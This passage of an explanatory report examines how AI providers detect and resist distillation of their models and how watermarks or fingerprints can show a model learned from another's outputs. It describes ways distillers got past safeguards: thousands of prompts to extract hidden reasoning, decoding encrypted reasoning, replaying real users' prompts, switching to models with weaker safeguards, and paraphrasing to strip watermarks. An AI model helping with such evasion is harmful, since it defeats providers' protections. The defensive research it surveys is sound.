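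None of these signs is conclusive. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) lists common ways to distil a model, such as asking it to show its reasoning, criticise someone else's, grade answers and explain the grades, or generate examples. It notes that each also has harmless uses. A teacher may ask for worked solutions, and a company testing its customer-service software may have a strong model grade thousands of replies against the same rubric.

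Requests for a model's reasoning are stronger evidence of distillation when the provider hides that reasoning. Anthropic has built classifiers to detect attempts to make Claude write out its reasoning. In September, Anthropic described a laboratory that sent more than 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique to extract hidden reasoning. Most failed, and the laboratory then used the successful ones in a larger campaign. A curious customer might try a few such requests but is unlikely to send thousands.

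Providers also look for signs of distillation in the accounts themselves. Anthropic looks for accounts that share payment methods or infrastructure, or whose requests rise and fall together. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise providers to watch for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and for subscriptions that carry far more traffic than one person would generate. SecureWorld also lists frequent switching between models as a warning sign. But a start-up might do all of these things on the day it launches a product.

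Distillers can also disguise their requests by reusing those of real users. According to Anthropic, the Chinese company Xiaomi saved its own customers' conversations and coding sessions and replayed them through Claude. It sent more than 400,000 requests through more than 1,500 accounts over 20 days, or roughly 13 a day per account. A classifier looking for artificial prompts would have found little, because real users had written the prompts Xiaomi replayed. The accounts and how the requests arrived would have been better clues.

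Relays make distillation harder still to detect because they combine several customers' traffic in one account. If one of a relay account's twelve equally active customers is a distiller, eleven-twelfths of the traffic is ordinary, and a detector that classifies whole accounts may miss the distiller. Anthropic therefore tries to trace suspicious traffic to the organisation behind it, so that it can act against all of that organisation's accounts at once.

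### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate detector produces many false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose that a provider has a million accounts and that 1,000 belong to distillation campaigns. Its detector catches 95% of the campaign accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It flags 950 guilty accounts and 9,990 innocent ones, so the share of its alarms that are right is

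950 / (950 + 9,990) ≈ 8.7%

More generally, let b be the share of accounts that belong to campaigns, t the share of those that the detector catches, and f its false positive rate:

share of alarms that are right = bt / (bt + (1 − b)f)

When b is small, lowering the false positive rate f helps far more than raising t. If a detector caught every campaign account but also flagged 1% of the others, only 9.1% of the accounts it flagged would belong to a campaign. The next table shows the effect of lowering f while t stays at 95%.

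| False positive rate | Campaign accounts flagged | Innocent accounts flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 0.1% | 950 | 999 | 49% |
| 0.01% | 950 | 100 | 90% |

A provider can reduce false alarms by judging accounts in groups. In a group of 50 accounts that share a payment card, the original detector would flag an average of 0.5 accounts if the group were innocent and about 47 if it belonged to a campaign. If the detector's mistakes were independent, a provider that acted only when at least ten accounts in the group were flagged would almost never accuse an innocent group.

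A detector's mistakes about linked accounts often aren't independent. Fifty students on one course might use accounts that their university pays for, receive the same assignment on the same day, and all ask for step-by-step reasoning. If the detector mistook one of them for a distiller, it would probably make the same mistake about many of the others. Grouping accounts works best when they are linked by evidence that has few innocent explanations, such as the use of the same stolen card.

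The right response also depends on how reliable the alarm is. An alarm that is right 8.7% of the time may justify asking a customer for identification, which takes an honest person a few minutes, but it does not justify closing the account. Anthropic says it blocks requests and bans accounts when it is confident they belong to a campaign, but it has not published its false positive rate.

It is also unclear how quickly providers can detect distillation. Javaheri and colleagues infer from public reports that providers find patterns across many requests only in hindsight, and consider real-time detection an important problem for future research. Anthropic's September account of blocking requests suggests that the company can sometimes act during a campaign. Even so, it counted more than 151 million exchanges between May and July from operators it linked to Alibaba.

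### Checks on who gets access

Identity checks make new accounts more expensive to create. In February Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because people setting up fraudulent accounts had exploited those routes most often. By September its systems could also require identification from accounts that showed signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and it banned those that failed.

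The burden falls partly on the people those programmes are meant to help. A student or independent researcher may have no company to vouch for them, and some honest customers don't want to give an AI company their photograph and identity document. The checks also miss an important source of access, API keys stolen from legitimate businesses, because the account's registered owner is genuine. Closing the account to stop the thief also interrupts the business's work.

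Determined operators often regain access after being banned. In May Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave life-science researchers access to Claude from unsupported regions, and worked with partners to take down its relay networks. These measures raised the operator's costs, but it regained access within days. The case concerned dangerous biological research, not distillation, but the platform depended on the same kind of resellers.

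Providers can also share information, because a campaign spread over several companies may look small to each of them. Anthropic shares technical indicators, such as details of suspicious infrastructure, with other laboratories, cloud providers and the authorities. The three US agencies recommend more of this, and ASIS reports that the White House plans to tell AI companies about foreign campaigns and help them coordinate. SecureWorld points out that the agencies did not specify who would bring competing companies together or what legal protection those companies would have.

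Sharing information can also harm innocent customers. If one provider wrongly suspects a company, several others could come to suspect it too, and the company may not know which provider made the mistake. Shared account details can also reveal who uses which services.

### Limits on what the API returns

*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) reports that many providers have stopped offering token probabilities or now offer fewer of them. Developers can use these probabilities to spot answers the model was unsure about, and researchers can use them to study a model or check which one answered. Withholding them therefore makes model substitution harder to detect, and it does little to stop a distiller who is willing to train on text alone.

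Some providers have also stopped letting customers write the opening words of the model's answer. Anthropic removed this feature starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and Libon and colleagues take this as a sign that providers see it as relevant to security. DeepSeek still offers it. Developers had used the feature for harmless purposes such as keeping answers in a fixed format.

Hiding the reasoning trace is the most important restriction now in use. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all return summaries of their models' reasoning instead of the full text. As a result, customers can't see exactly how a model reached a wrong answer, and researchers who study how models reason have to rely on a summary that may leave out the step they care about. Besides hindering distillation, summaries can stop a model from exposing passwords or keys it has memorised.

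Encryption doesn't fully protect the reasoning trace either. Anthropic reports that Moonshot and DeepSeek got Claude to turn its encrypted reasoning back into readable text. With Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new API accounts from changing the instructions, tools or messages that precede the reasoning in a conversation, because distillers often edited them to make Claude reveal its reasoning. This restriction may also affect honest developers, because software that runs long tasks sometimes shortens earlier messages to save money.

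Distillers can also get much of what they want from a summary, as Javaheri's team found when they trained small models on reasoning rebuilt from summaries. The researchers argue that any provider faces this difficulty. A mathematician who asks for a proof needs the same steps as a distiller who wants to train a model to write proofs, so leaving steps out harms both.

Limits on particular subjects can hinder distillation. Anthropic says that Zhipu, the Chinese company known abroad as Z.ai, tried to distil hacking skills from Claude Fable but gave up because of the model's cybersecurity safeguards. Zhipu's staff then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, whose safeguards they considered weaker. Such safeguards can also obstruct honest security researchers, which is easier to justify in a dangerous field than in ordinary programming.

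### Antidistillation sampling

Some researchers have tried to leave the model's text visible while making it bad training material. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, change how the teacher chooses each token. Ordinary sampling follows the teacher's probabilities. Their method also favours tokens that would harm a student trained on them. For each possible next token v after a text x, it sets

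P(v) = (1 / Z) · exp[ log p_T(v | x) / τ + λ · Δ(v) ]

Here p_T is the teacher's own probability, τ is the sampling temperature, and Z makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Δ(v) estimates how much harm training on v would do, and λ sets the weight of that estimate. When λ is zero, the rule is ordinary sampling.

Suppose τ is 1 and the teacher gives two words probabilities of 60% and 40%. If λ · Δ is −0.5 for the first word and +0.5 for the second, the new probabilities are about 36% and 64%. Both words were reasonable choices, so a reader might notice nothing. But a large enough λ can also make a nonsensical word likely. If one word has a probability of 0.1% and the only alternative has 99.9%, they become equally likely when λ · Δ is 6.9 higher for the first word than for the second.

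The provider does not know which student a distiller will train, so it uses a small model of its own as a stand-in, called a proxy student. Let θ be the proxy's weights and ℓ(θ) its loss on a skill that the provider wants to protect, such as solving mathematics problems. The gradient g = ∇ℓ(θ) is the direction in which changing the weights raises that loss fastest. Moving the weights a tiny distance ε along g produces a slightly damaged copy of the proxy. The estimate of harm compares the two:

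Δ(v) = [log p(v | x; θ + εg) − log p(v | x; θ)] / ε

A token scores highly if the damaged copy assigns it a higher probability than the original proxy does. Training on such a token tends to make the proxy more like the damaged copy.

The mathematics behind this saves a great deal of work. One small training step on token v moves the proxy's weights by η · ∇log p(v | x; θ), where η is the size of the step. The resulting change in the loss is approximately

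η · ∇ℓ(θ) · ∇log p(v | x; θ)

The product of the two gradients measures both how much training on v would raise the loss and how fast the log probability of v rises as the weights move along g. The provider therefore doesn't need to train and test a separate copy of the proxy for every token in the vocabulary. It computes g once, stores the damaged copy, and runs both versions of the proxy once for each token the teacher writes.

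In the experiments, the teacher was a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The proxy was a smaller Qwen model and the student a Llama model, so the defence had to work on a student from a different model family. Savani and colleagues wanted to make the student worse than it had been before distillation. Antidistillation sampling did this while the teacher's accuracy was still 70%, whereas raising the temperature did it only when the teacher's accuracy had fallen to 20%.

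That is a large improvement over random noise, but 70% is still well below the 88.8% that the same teacher scores without any defence on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. At about 71% accuracy, one trace begins with a string of unrelated words and a refusal to help, then gives a correct solution. At 82%, another trace reads almost normally apart from a few misplaced words. In the settings that Libon and colleagues examined, the method cut student accuracy by about 40% for a 20% fall in teacher accuracy.

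### How the sampling defence fails

Those results assume that the distiller asks each question once and trains on the answers it gets. Libon's team repeated the experiment with the same models but gave the distiller slightly more freedom. Routine cleaning of the collected text was enough to lift the student above its untrained score at every setting where the teacher kept at least 70% accuracy. When the distiller could also make twice as many requests as it had questions, the student recovered almost completely at the three weakest of the five settings. When the distiller had more control over how each answer began and could make enough requests, the student almost recovered at all five.

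The cost to honest customers helps to explain why this is a serious weakness. If each answer has a 70% chance of being right, a customer who keeps asking until one is correct will need on average

1 / 0.7 ≈ 1.4 attempts

A provider that weakens its answers has to let honest customers retry, and a distiller can retry just as often. At the stronger settings Libon and colleagues tested, giving the distiller only as many attempts as an honest customer would need let the student model recover nearly all of its lost performance. Customers would therefore have to put up with retries while the provider gained little protection.

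Reinforcement learning also weakens the defence. Javaheri and colleagues tested the defence at three strengths, which reduced the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86% relative to normal. Each made a small Qwen student worse immediately after distillation. After reinforcement learning, the students from the two weaker settings nearly caught up with one trained on clean answers, and they beat a model that had undergone reinforcement learning without any distillation. The strongest setting did lasting damage, but it also made the teacher almost useless to everyone. These students had only half a billion parameters, so the exact figures may not apply to commercial models.

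### Rewriting the reasoning

Another approach lets the teacher answer normally and then changes its reasoning trace. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) have a second language model rewrite each finished trace while keeping the final answer. In the simplest version, they instruct this model to make the trace unhelpful for distillation.

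Their better version searches for an instruction that does more damage. One model proposes instructions, and the rewriter applies each to 100 mathematics problems. The researchers train several small proxy students on the results and score the instruction by the average accuracy it costs them:

score = average over proxy students of (accuracy after clean traces − accuracy after rewritten traces)

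The model that writes the instructions is given the scores of earlier ones and uses them to write new instructions. After five rounds, the best-scoring instruction was to write in a formal, highly technical style that a non-specialist would struggle to follow.

On GSM8K, the teacher's accuracy rose from 88.8% to 91.6% because the rewriter corrected some of its mistakes. The table shows the accuracy (%) of students trained on the original traces, the rewritten traces, or only the final answers.

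| Student | Original traces | Rewritten traces | Final answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 30.1 | 5.9 | 4.2 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 57.7 | 8.6 | 5.2 |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 74.9 | 13.6 | 6.1 |

The rewritten traces were therefore little better for training than no traces at all, while customers still had an explanation to read. On MATH, a harder set of mathematics problems, the Qwen student's accuracy fell from 44.2% to 13.7%. The effect was smaller for the Llama students, which had learned less from the original traces.

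The teacher would improve less if a frontier provider used this method. In the main experiment, the rewriter had 120 billion parameters and the teacher had seven billion, so the rewriter could correct the teacher's work. A company protecting its best model has no stronger model to do the rewriting. When both models had 120 billion parameters, the teacher's accuracy barely changed, from 93.5% to 93.3%, while the three-billion-parameter student's still fell sharply, from 54.5% to 19.9%. However, the provider would have to run an expensive model a second time for every protected answer.

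Customers would also receive explanations written to be hard to follow. A language model rated the rewritten traces 3.83 out of 5 for quality on average, close to the originals' 4.01 and well above the 2.71 for antidistillation sampling. But a model's readability scores may be a poor guide to what a student learning mathematics can understand, especially when the instruction is to make the text difficult for non-specialists.

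It isn't clear why rewriting works so well. When Ma and colleagues prompted the teacher to use the difficult style from the start, its traces were nearly as good for training as ordinary ones, so difficult vocabulary alone can't explain why rewritten traces are worse. The rewriter may remove or disguise connections between steps that the student needs.

When a distiller paraphrased the traces or gave more weight to their important steps, the students became even worse. But the paraphrasing tool was built to reword sentences, not to reconstruct an argument, and Ma and colleagues tested only ordinary fine-tuning, without the reinforcement learning that undid weaker forms of antidistillation sampling. The results from reasoning summaries suggest that a capable model could rebuild something useful from the rewritten text if it still contains the important ideas. Until someone tests such reconstruction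 together with reinforcement learning, trace rewriting is promising but unproven against a well-funded laboratory.

### Changing answers in secret

Antidistillation sampling and trace rewriting are known only from research papers. A leak of the source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, suggests that the company has altered what distillers collect in a different way. According to Libon and colleagues, the code caused the API to add invented tools to Claude's instructions in some sessions. A student trained on those sessions could learn to rely on tools that don't exist. The leak also showed the API summarising what the model writes between its uses of real tools.

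The US agencies want providers to go further and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. As SecureWorld describes the advice, a provider might return shallower reasoning, a different but correct route to the answer, or a changed style, without telling the account holder. A distiller who learned of the change could move to another account. The agencies say that Chinese companies already have systems for checking the quality of what they collect and detecting such countermeasures. The more damaging a change is, the easier it is to notice, so one subtle enough to escape those checks may do little damage.

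The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* objects that every false positive is an ordinary customer who receives worse answers. The detector in the earlier example would affect 9,990 such customers. Unlike customers who are wrongly banned, they wouldn't know to complain or go elsewhere. A different but correct route to an answer might do an honest customer little harm, but shallower reasoning could miss a bug that the model would otherwise have found.

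Providers may mistake researchers for distillers, because someone testing a model's abilities also sends many similar questions, often asks for reasoning, and concentrates on a few skills. If the provider secretly weakened the answers, the researcher would publish results for a worse model than the one on sale. The agencies say providers should tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about changes, but a provider must first recognise who they are. Independent researchers who use ordinary accounts are the most likely to be missed.

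Anthropic's September list of measures includes blocked requests, bans, summaries and identity checks, but not secretly weakened answers. If providers did weaken answers this way, dishonest resellers would also be harder to detect. A customer whose answers suddenly got worse could not easily tell whether the reseller had switched to a cheaper model or the provider had mistaken the reseller's account for a distiller's.

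## Can a finished model be shown to have learned from another's outputs?

Provider logs can show who collected a model's answers, but not whether anyone trained on them. To find that out, an investigator has to examine the finished model for patterns it learned from the provider's model, or for traces of a watermark that the provider hid in that model's text.

### A model that calls itself Claude

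The most popular evidence is a model identifying itself as a different model. Antipov (2026), in *Секретный промпт превращает китайский ИИ в честного американского диссидента*, reported that Z.ai's GLM 5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 had identified themselves as Claude in some conversations. American officials accuse Moonshot of training K3 on Claude Fable 5, and K3's use of the name appears to support that accusation.

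The name a model gives itself is weak evidence that it learned from another model's outputs, because a model can't inspect its own training history. It gives whatever name its training data and instructions make likely. The web contains many conversations in which an assistant introduces itself as Claude or ChatGPT, and a developer that trains on web pages will collect some of them without sending Claude a request. An instruction can also set the name, as Cai and colleagues found when they told several models that they were Llama. According to Antipov, telling the Chinese models that they were Claude also removed their political filters. The models may have learned that behaviour from Claude's answers or from the many descriptions of Claude online.

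A developer can also change the name a model gives itself with a little extra training. RedUSERS's *Kimi ya no se presenta como Claude* (2026) reports in its headline that Kimi no longer introduces itself as Claude. Neither this change nor the earlier behaviour shows whether Moonshot trained Kimi on Claude's outputs.

Early imitators of ChatGPT copied its frequent use of lists, but existing tools for recognising models by their style or other behaviour do badly at detecting distillation. Huang, Tong and Chen (2026), in *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested three such tools, including one based on style, on 64 students distilled from models that handle both images and text. All three separated the students from unrelated models about as well as random guessing. Other methods rank possible teachers by how closely the suspect resembles them, but some model will rank first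 even if the suspect learned from none of them.

### A mark hidden in the choice of words

A provider can plant better evidence in advance. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026) builds on the green-list watermark, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed in 2023. Before the model chooses each token, a program combines a secret key with the last few tokens and uses the result to select a share γ of the vocabulary, called the green list. It then adds a bonus to the score of every green token. If a green token and a non-green token each had a 50% chance of being chosen, a bonus of 1 would raise the green token's chance to 73%. The list changes with the preceding tokens, so no single token appears suspiciously often.

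Anyone with the key can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens. In n tokens of unmarked text, about γn should be green. If G of them are green, the surplus in standard deviations is

z = (G − γn) / √(nγ(1 − γ))

Suppose γ is 0.25 and a text of 1,000 tokens contains 300 green ones, where chance would give about 250:

z = (300 − 250) / √(1,000 × 0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 3.7

Chance alone would produce a surplus this large only about once in several thousand texts.

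The bonus has little effect where the model has no real choice of words. After "The capital of France is", the model will write "Paris" whether or not that word is green. Anthropic acknowledges that its own watermarks may not show up in very short or narrowly factual passages, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Explains How Claude's New Text Watermark Works, Flags Its Limitations*.

Chang and colleagues note that Anthropic has watermarked text from newly released Claude models since August 2026. They group its watermark with "distortion-free" schemes, which leave the model's probabilities unchanged and use the key to steer the random draw. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says the company is adding marks to older models too, though on several of them the mark may be unreliable if the customer changes the sampling settings. Kimi K3 came out in July, before the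 watermarking began, so this watermark can't show whether K3 learned from Fable 5.

A student model can inherit its teacher's watermark. If the teacher often uses green words after a particular phrase, training makes the student more likely to do the same, so its answers also contain a surplus of green words, though a smaller one than the teacher's. In 2024 Sander and colleagues called watermarked text "radioactive" because it leaves this trace in models trained on it. Their test counts green words in the suspect model's answers, but only those that follow word sequences also found in the teacher's watermarked text.

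Chang and colleagues found this test fragile. When the green list depends on several preceding tokens instead of one, each sequence appears less often in the student's training data, so the student learns less of the pattern. A low sampling temperature also weakens the watermark, because the teacher nearly always outputs its most likely token and the key rarely changes the choice.

Distillers can also try to remove the mark, an approach Pan and colleagues tested in 2025. *Asking Back* (Yang, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2026) says this line of work shows that rewriting the collected answers before training can remove the mark while the student model keeps the knowledge.

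### Stronger marks

Four methods from 2026 try to plant a mark that a student learns more reliably, or to read a faint one more accurately.

Despite its name, antidistillation fingerprinting plants a watermark. The ordinary green-list bonus raises sensible and absurd green words alike, which damages the text without teaching the student much. To decide which words to favour, Xu and colleagues use a proxy student, as antidistillation sampling does. If the proxy gives token t a probability qₜ, and L is the total probability of all the green tokens, the adjustment to t's score is proportional to

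Δₜ = qₜ · (gₜ − L)

where gₜ is 1 if the token is green and 0 if it isn't. Suppose the proxy gives a non-green word 60% and two green words 30% and 10%. Then L is 0.4, and the adjustments are −0.24, +0.18 and +0.06. A nonsensical green word has a probability near zero, so it gets almost no help.

To test a suspect, Xu's team measures the share g of its tokens that are green at n different points. If the suspect never learned from marked text, the probability of a share at least that high is no more than

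p = exp(−2n(g − γ)²)

With γ at 0.5, a 1,000-token text in which 55% of the tokens are green has a p-value of 0.7%. But the method makes the teacher's output worse. At the watermark strength used to measure false alarms, the teacher solved 67% of school mathematics problems. In tests by Ma and colleagues, the same model scored 89% without a watermark.

The watermark basin method leaves the planting to existing watermarks and improves the reading. Chang's team found that training on marked text pushes a student's weights slightly in a direction specific to the key, in addition to the larger changes that teach it the task. An auditor who has only the suspect's answers can't see its weights, but can estimate this direction with a separate small model, called the probe:

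1. The auditor collects answers from the suspect, and answers from the teacher marked with the real key and with 999 decoy keys that the provider never used.
2. For each collection, the auditor calculates how the probe's weights would have to change to make that text more likely.
3. The auditor removes the changes that text from unrelated models also produces, and measures how closely the suspect's remaining direction matches each key's.

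If M is the number of decoys, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of decoys that match at least as well as the real key) / (M + 1)

If the real key beats all 999 decoys, the p-value is 0.001. The test uses about a million tokens of the suspect model's output, which would cost roughly $10 at the illustrative price of $10 per million.

Ma and colleagues rewrite reasoning traces both to weaken students trained on them and to plant a secret association in those students. Their rewriting model inserts a statement of the form "trigger = target" into 10% of the traces. The provider later puts the trigger in questions to the suspect model and checks whether the target appears in the answers. A student that never saw the marked traces is unlikely to produce the target, but honest customers would also find an odd statement in about one in ten of the explanations they receive.

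Yang and colleagues mark the teacher model's conversational behavior. They give it a hidden instruction to end its answers with a follow-up question, such as what the user intends to do. In a study with 20 participants, conversations with these marks scored within 0.22 points of unmarked ones on a five-point scale, so users apparently didn't mind them.

| Method | Students tested | Detection | False positives |
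|---|---|---|---|
| Antidistillation fingerprinting (Xu and colleagues) | 100 marked and 100 unmarked, school mathematics | 55%, against 24% for an ordinary green list | None of the 100 unmarked students |
| Watermark basins (Chang and colleagues) | 1,200 students of 24 designs, mathematics | 79% when the mark depends on the shortest word sequences, 45% on the longest; 29% and 1.3% for Sander's test | 0.1% |
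| Secret association (Ma and colleagues) | Three model types, school mathematics | 99–100% with 20 questions | 0–2% |
| Follow-up questions (Yang and colleagues) | 63 students from three model families, general prompts | 41–81% of answers had the mark when the teacher was told to use it every time | 0–1.7% of answers from unmarked students |

These rates aren't directly comparable. When a test flags none of 100 innocent students, its false positive rate could still be about 3%. Ma and colleagues repeated their test 100 times with different prompts, so their figure reflects the choice of prompts more than the variety of innocent models. Yang's team counted answers instead of classifying each model, and it trained base models that had never learned to be assistants. The team chose them because an ordinary assistant may already ask follow-up questions, but a real suspect would be an ordinary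 assistant.

False positives can make a detection method useless even if it catches most distilled models. Ma and colleagues also tested an older watermark that replaces words with synonyms. With five questions, it detected 94–99% of the distilled models but also flagged 76–80% of the undistilled ones.

### Tests that need no mark

Most of the campaigns that providers have reported took place before Claude's watermark existed, so investigating them requires a test that works on text without a watermark. In *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, Chen and Du (2026) train "shadow models" to see how a suspect model would behave if it had learned from the teacher and if it had not. They train one group on the teacher's reasoning for a set of questions. They train the other group from the same base model on reference answers to the same questions, with no access to the teacher.

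The auditor then measures how well each shadow model predicts the teacher's reasoning. For question i, the scores of each group form a distribution, which Chen and Du approximate with a bell curve. A suspect f with score s on that question contributes

λᵢ = log[ p(s | distilled group) / p(s | independent group) ]

Suppose the distilled models average −0.8 on a question and the independent ones −1.2, both with a standard deviation of 0.2. A suspect scoring −0.9 contributes (0.3² − 0.1²) / (2 × 0.2²) = 1, which means the score is about 2.7 times as likely if the suspect is distilled. One such result proves very little. The test therefore adds the contributions from all the questions into a total, Λ(f), and compares it with the totals of the M independent shadow models:

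p = (1 + number of independent models with totals at least as high as the suspect's) / (M + 1)

The researchers could barely tell distilled suspect models from independent ones using single questions, but using 500 questions together, they classified every model correctly.

The experiment used only one teacher, a Qwen model with seven billion parameters, and one base model, a Llama with three billion. With 50 shadow models in each group, the lowest possible p-value was 1/51, or about 2%. Reaching 0.1% would take 999 independent shadow models, and training that many at frontier scale would be extremely expensive.

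The test also assumes that the auditor's questions come from the suspect's training set and that the suspect was trained the same way as the shadow models. A provider that has identified a distiller's accounts would have suitable questions in its logs. The test could then show that the laboratory trained its released model on the answers it collected, which the logs alone can't establish. But the auditor would still have to guess the laboratory's training method. The innocent models in the experiment also learned from reference answers, while a real innocent model may have learned from a third company's reasoning traces, which could resemble the teacher's much more closely.

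DistillTrace, which Huang's team developed, is cheaper because it trains no shadow models. The auditor calculates how likely the teacher would have been to write the suspect's answers, and compares that with the same calculation for answers from four unrelated models. The comparison accounts for easy questions, on which every model writes something the teacher would be likely to write. The provider can run the teacher itself, so the test needs only text from the suspect. With 200 questions, at a cost of about 57 cents, it caught only 33% of the 64 distilled students at a false positive rate of 1%.

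### Mixed data, rewriting and further training

A laboratory may distil from many teachers. The American agencies name twelve models in DeepSeek's case. If these supplied equal shares of the training data, each would account for about 8%. Chang's test did no better than chance when 10% or less of the traces carried the mark, though it detected more than 90% of students when three-quarters did, at a false positive rate of 1%. Antidistillation fingerprinting also weakens as the marked share falls. The secret association needs to be in only a tenth of the traces, but Ma and colleagues assumed that all the traces came from one teacher.

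Paraphrasing affects the methods differently. It made the secret association easier to detect, perhaps because the association depends on meaning and not on exact words. With watermark basins, rewriting the traces still leaves a residue in the student's weights, but an outside tester can no longer detect it from the student's answers. Yang's team reworded only the prompts it sent to the teacher, not the answers, and this cut the teacher's use of the mark from 91% to 60%. A distiller who noticed the follow-up questions could also delete them.

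Paraphrasing also brought the suspects in Chen and Du's test closer to the innocent group, although the test still flagged all of them at a 5% threshold. Training the shadow models on paraphrased text restored clear separation, but to do this in practice, the auditor would have to know or guess that the distiller had paraphrased.

Further training can hide a watermark without removing it. Reinforcement learning hardly affected Chang's test, but ordinary fine-tuning on other, unmarked data reduced its detection rate to 1–16%, at a false positive rate of 1%. A test that uses the weights and the original traces still detected 82–100% of the same students. A provider may be able to run this second test, because several of the accused Chinese companies publish their weights and the provider may have the traces in its logs. If the student is a closed model, an outside tester can use only the weaker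 test, which doesn't require the weights.

Some APIs also rule out Chen and Du's text-only measurement. It checks which token the suspect would choose at each point in the teacher's reasoning, so the tester has to be able to make the suspect continue text it didn't write. DistillTrace doesn't require this, but its results depend on settings the seller controls. Its detection rate fell from 33% to 12% when the suspect ran with a different system prompt, and to 10% when its sampling settings changed.

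A negative result may also mean only that the auditor tested the wrong subject. Chang's team distilled students on mathematics, then looked for the watermark in their answers on several subjects. With the most easily learned version of the watermark and a false positive rate of 1%, they detected every student when they tested on similar mathematics problems, but only 5% of students on programming and 1% on general conversation.

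### How an innocent model can look guilty

A mark can reach a model through text that somebody else published. Users post Claude's answers online, and Claude also translates and proofreads people's own writing. As the Free Press Journal notes, a detected mark means only that Claude may have processed the text. The collections of purported Claude reasoning that Qian found on Hugging Face could spread a mark the same way. A student model trained on them would have learned from Claude, but its developer might never have opened an account or agreed to Anthropic's terms.

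If a student writes marked text and another developer trains a model on it, that model may also carry a trace of the mark, even though its developer never used the teacher. Each such step would probably dilute the mark, and Chang's results suggest that small amounts go undetected. But a more sensitive test would catch more of these developers along with more distillers.

Models built on the same foundation can resemble each other without either learning from the other. Huang and colleagues compared Qwen3-VL-8B with InternVL3.5-8B, which different teams trained on top of the same Qwen language model. Three tests that use only a model's answers gave them similarity scores of 0.96 to 1.00, where 1 means identical. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures*, study how to find modified copies of a model's weights, a related problem, and warn about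 falsely accusing independently trained models. Their method compares the suspect with both the source model and unrelated models. At a false positive rate of 3%, it detected 54% to 100% of the modified copies, depending on the source model. A distilled student may share no weights with its teacher, so a test for copied weights can't settle a distillation case.

Screening many models, like screening accounts, can produce mostly false alarms when few suspects are guilty. Suppose that 10 of 500 newly released models learned from a particular teacher. At DistillTrace's rates, an auditor would flag about three of the ten and five of the 490 innocent models. At the best rates in Chang's study, the auditor would flag about eight of the ten and would accuse an innocent developer in about half of surveys this size. A p-value of 2% means that about one innocent model in 50 would look at least as guilty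 as the suspect, provided the comparison models represent innocent models fairly. It does not mean that the suspect is 98% likely to be guilty.

### What would count as proof

The strongest case would connect particular answers to a particular model. Xu and colleagues expect providers to mark only the answers sent to suspicious accounts, to spare ordinary customers. If each group of accounts also had its own key, a mark in the finished model would show which group's answers it had learned from, not just that it had learned from Claude text. The provider would still have to rule out leaks, because a relay's customers could have posted some of the marked answers online.

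An independent examiner should run the test, with the key, the questions and the threshold fixed beforehand. Otherwise an accuser could try dozens of keys or subjects and report only the one that worked. The examiner should also test models known not to be distilled from the provider's, but built on the same base model as the suspected one and trained on similar web data. The provider would want to keep the key secret, since publishing it would let distillers check their data for the mark.

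A court can also consider payment records, messages between engineers and the training data itself. If the training data contained the teacher model's answers, it would show this directly, without a statistical test. Foreign laboratories are unlikely to hand over such evidence willingly, so a statistical test may be most useful as a reason to demand it.

Outside researchers can't demand a laboratory's training files, but they can run its model if the weights are published. A provider could release a sample of the answers it says the laboratory collected, along with comparable answers that it never sent. Researchers could then check whether the laboratory's model predicts the first set unusually well, compared with models known to be independent.

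## How do services pass off one model as another, and how common is it?

A seller can save money on a request by substituting a cheaper model or by running the advertised model more cheaply. Either may give the customer a worse answer, and outside tests often can't distinguish between the two.

### Forms of substitution

Sellers save the most by answering with a small open-weight model under a premium name, because they can run it themselves for very little. Using an older or smaller model from the same family saves less but is harder to spot. When Cai and colleagues asked models about themselves, the answers gave at most the family and the developer. Questions about size or compression got correct answers less than 5% of the time. A customer who pays for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters but receives the one with eight billion therefore probably couldn't tell by asking it.

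A seller can also serve the right model but compress its weights or limit its reasoning. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) compared 15 hosts of the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Flash at their default settings. The model reasoned on at least 99% of requests at 11 hosts, on none at three, and on 38% at one. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, 2026) argue that a reseller that charges by the token gains nothing by cutting reasoning short, because it then sells fewer tokens. This is true only if the reseller counts tokens honestly.

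Some resellers may drop part of a long conversation to save on input costs. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten commercial resellers with a 25-turn conversation that gave the model an identity and a user's preference, then asked about them at the end. GPT-4o passed the last check in all five runs through OpenAI's API, but in two of five through one reseller. That reseller may have cut the early turns or used a weaker model.

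Finally, a seller can do any of these things on only some requests, so a customer who repeats a disappointing request may get a good answer the second time.

### Deception, faults and disclosed routing

Receiving a different model from the one requested doesn't always mean the seller is cheating. The customer may have agreed to a fallback model for busy periods, and some services openly choose a model for each request. A seller can also misconfigure its service, or return an old stored answer to save time.

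One relay that Zhang and colleagues audited buys from more than 54 suppliers and labels some of its endpoints as degraded, distilled or unstable but cheap. Because those labels warn customers, the auditors tested only the endpoints that the relay described as official. They call it a "deceptive model claim" when a seller offers one model and the fingerprint matches another, but they say the term doesn't establish the seller's intent. "Deceptive" still suggests intent to most readers, so "mismatch" is a safer description of what they measured.

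### The CISPA audit

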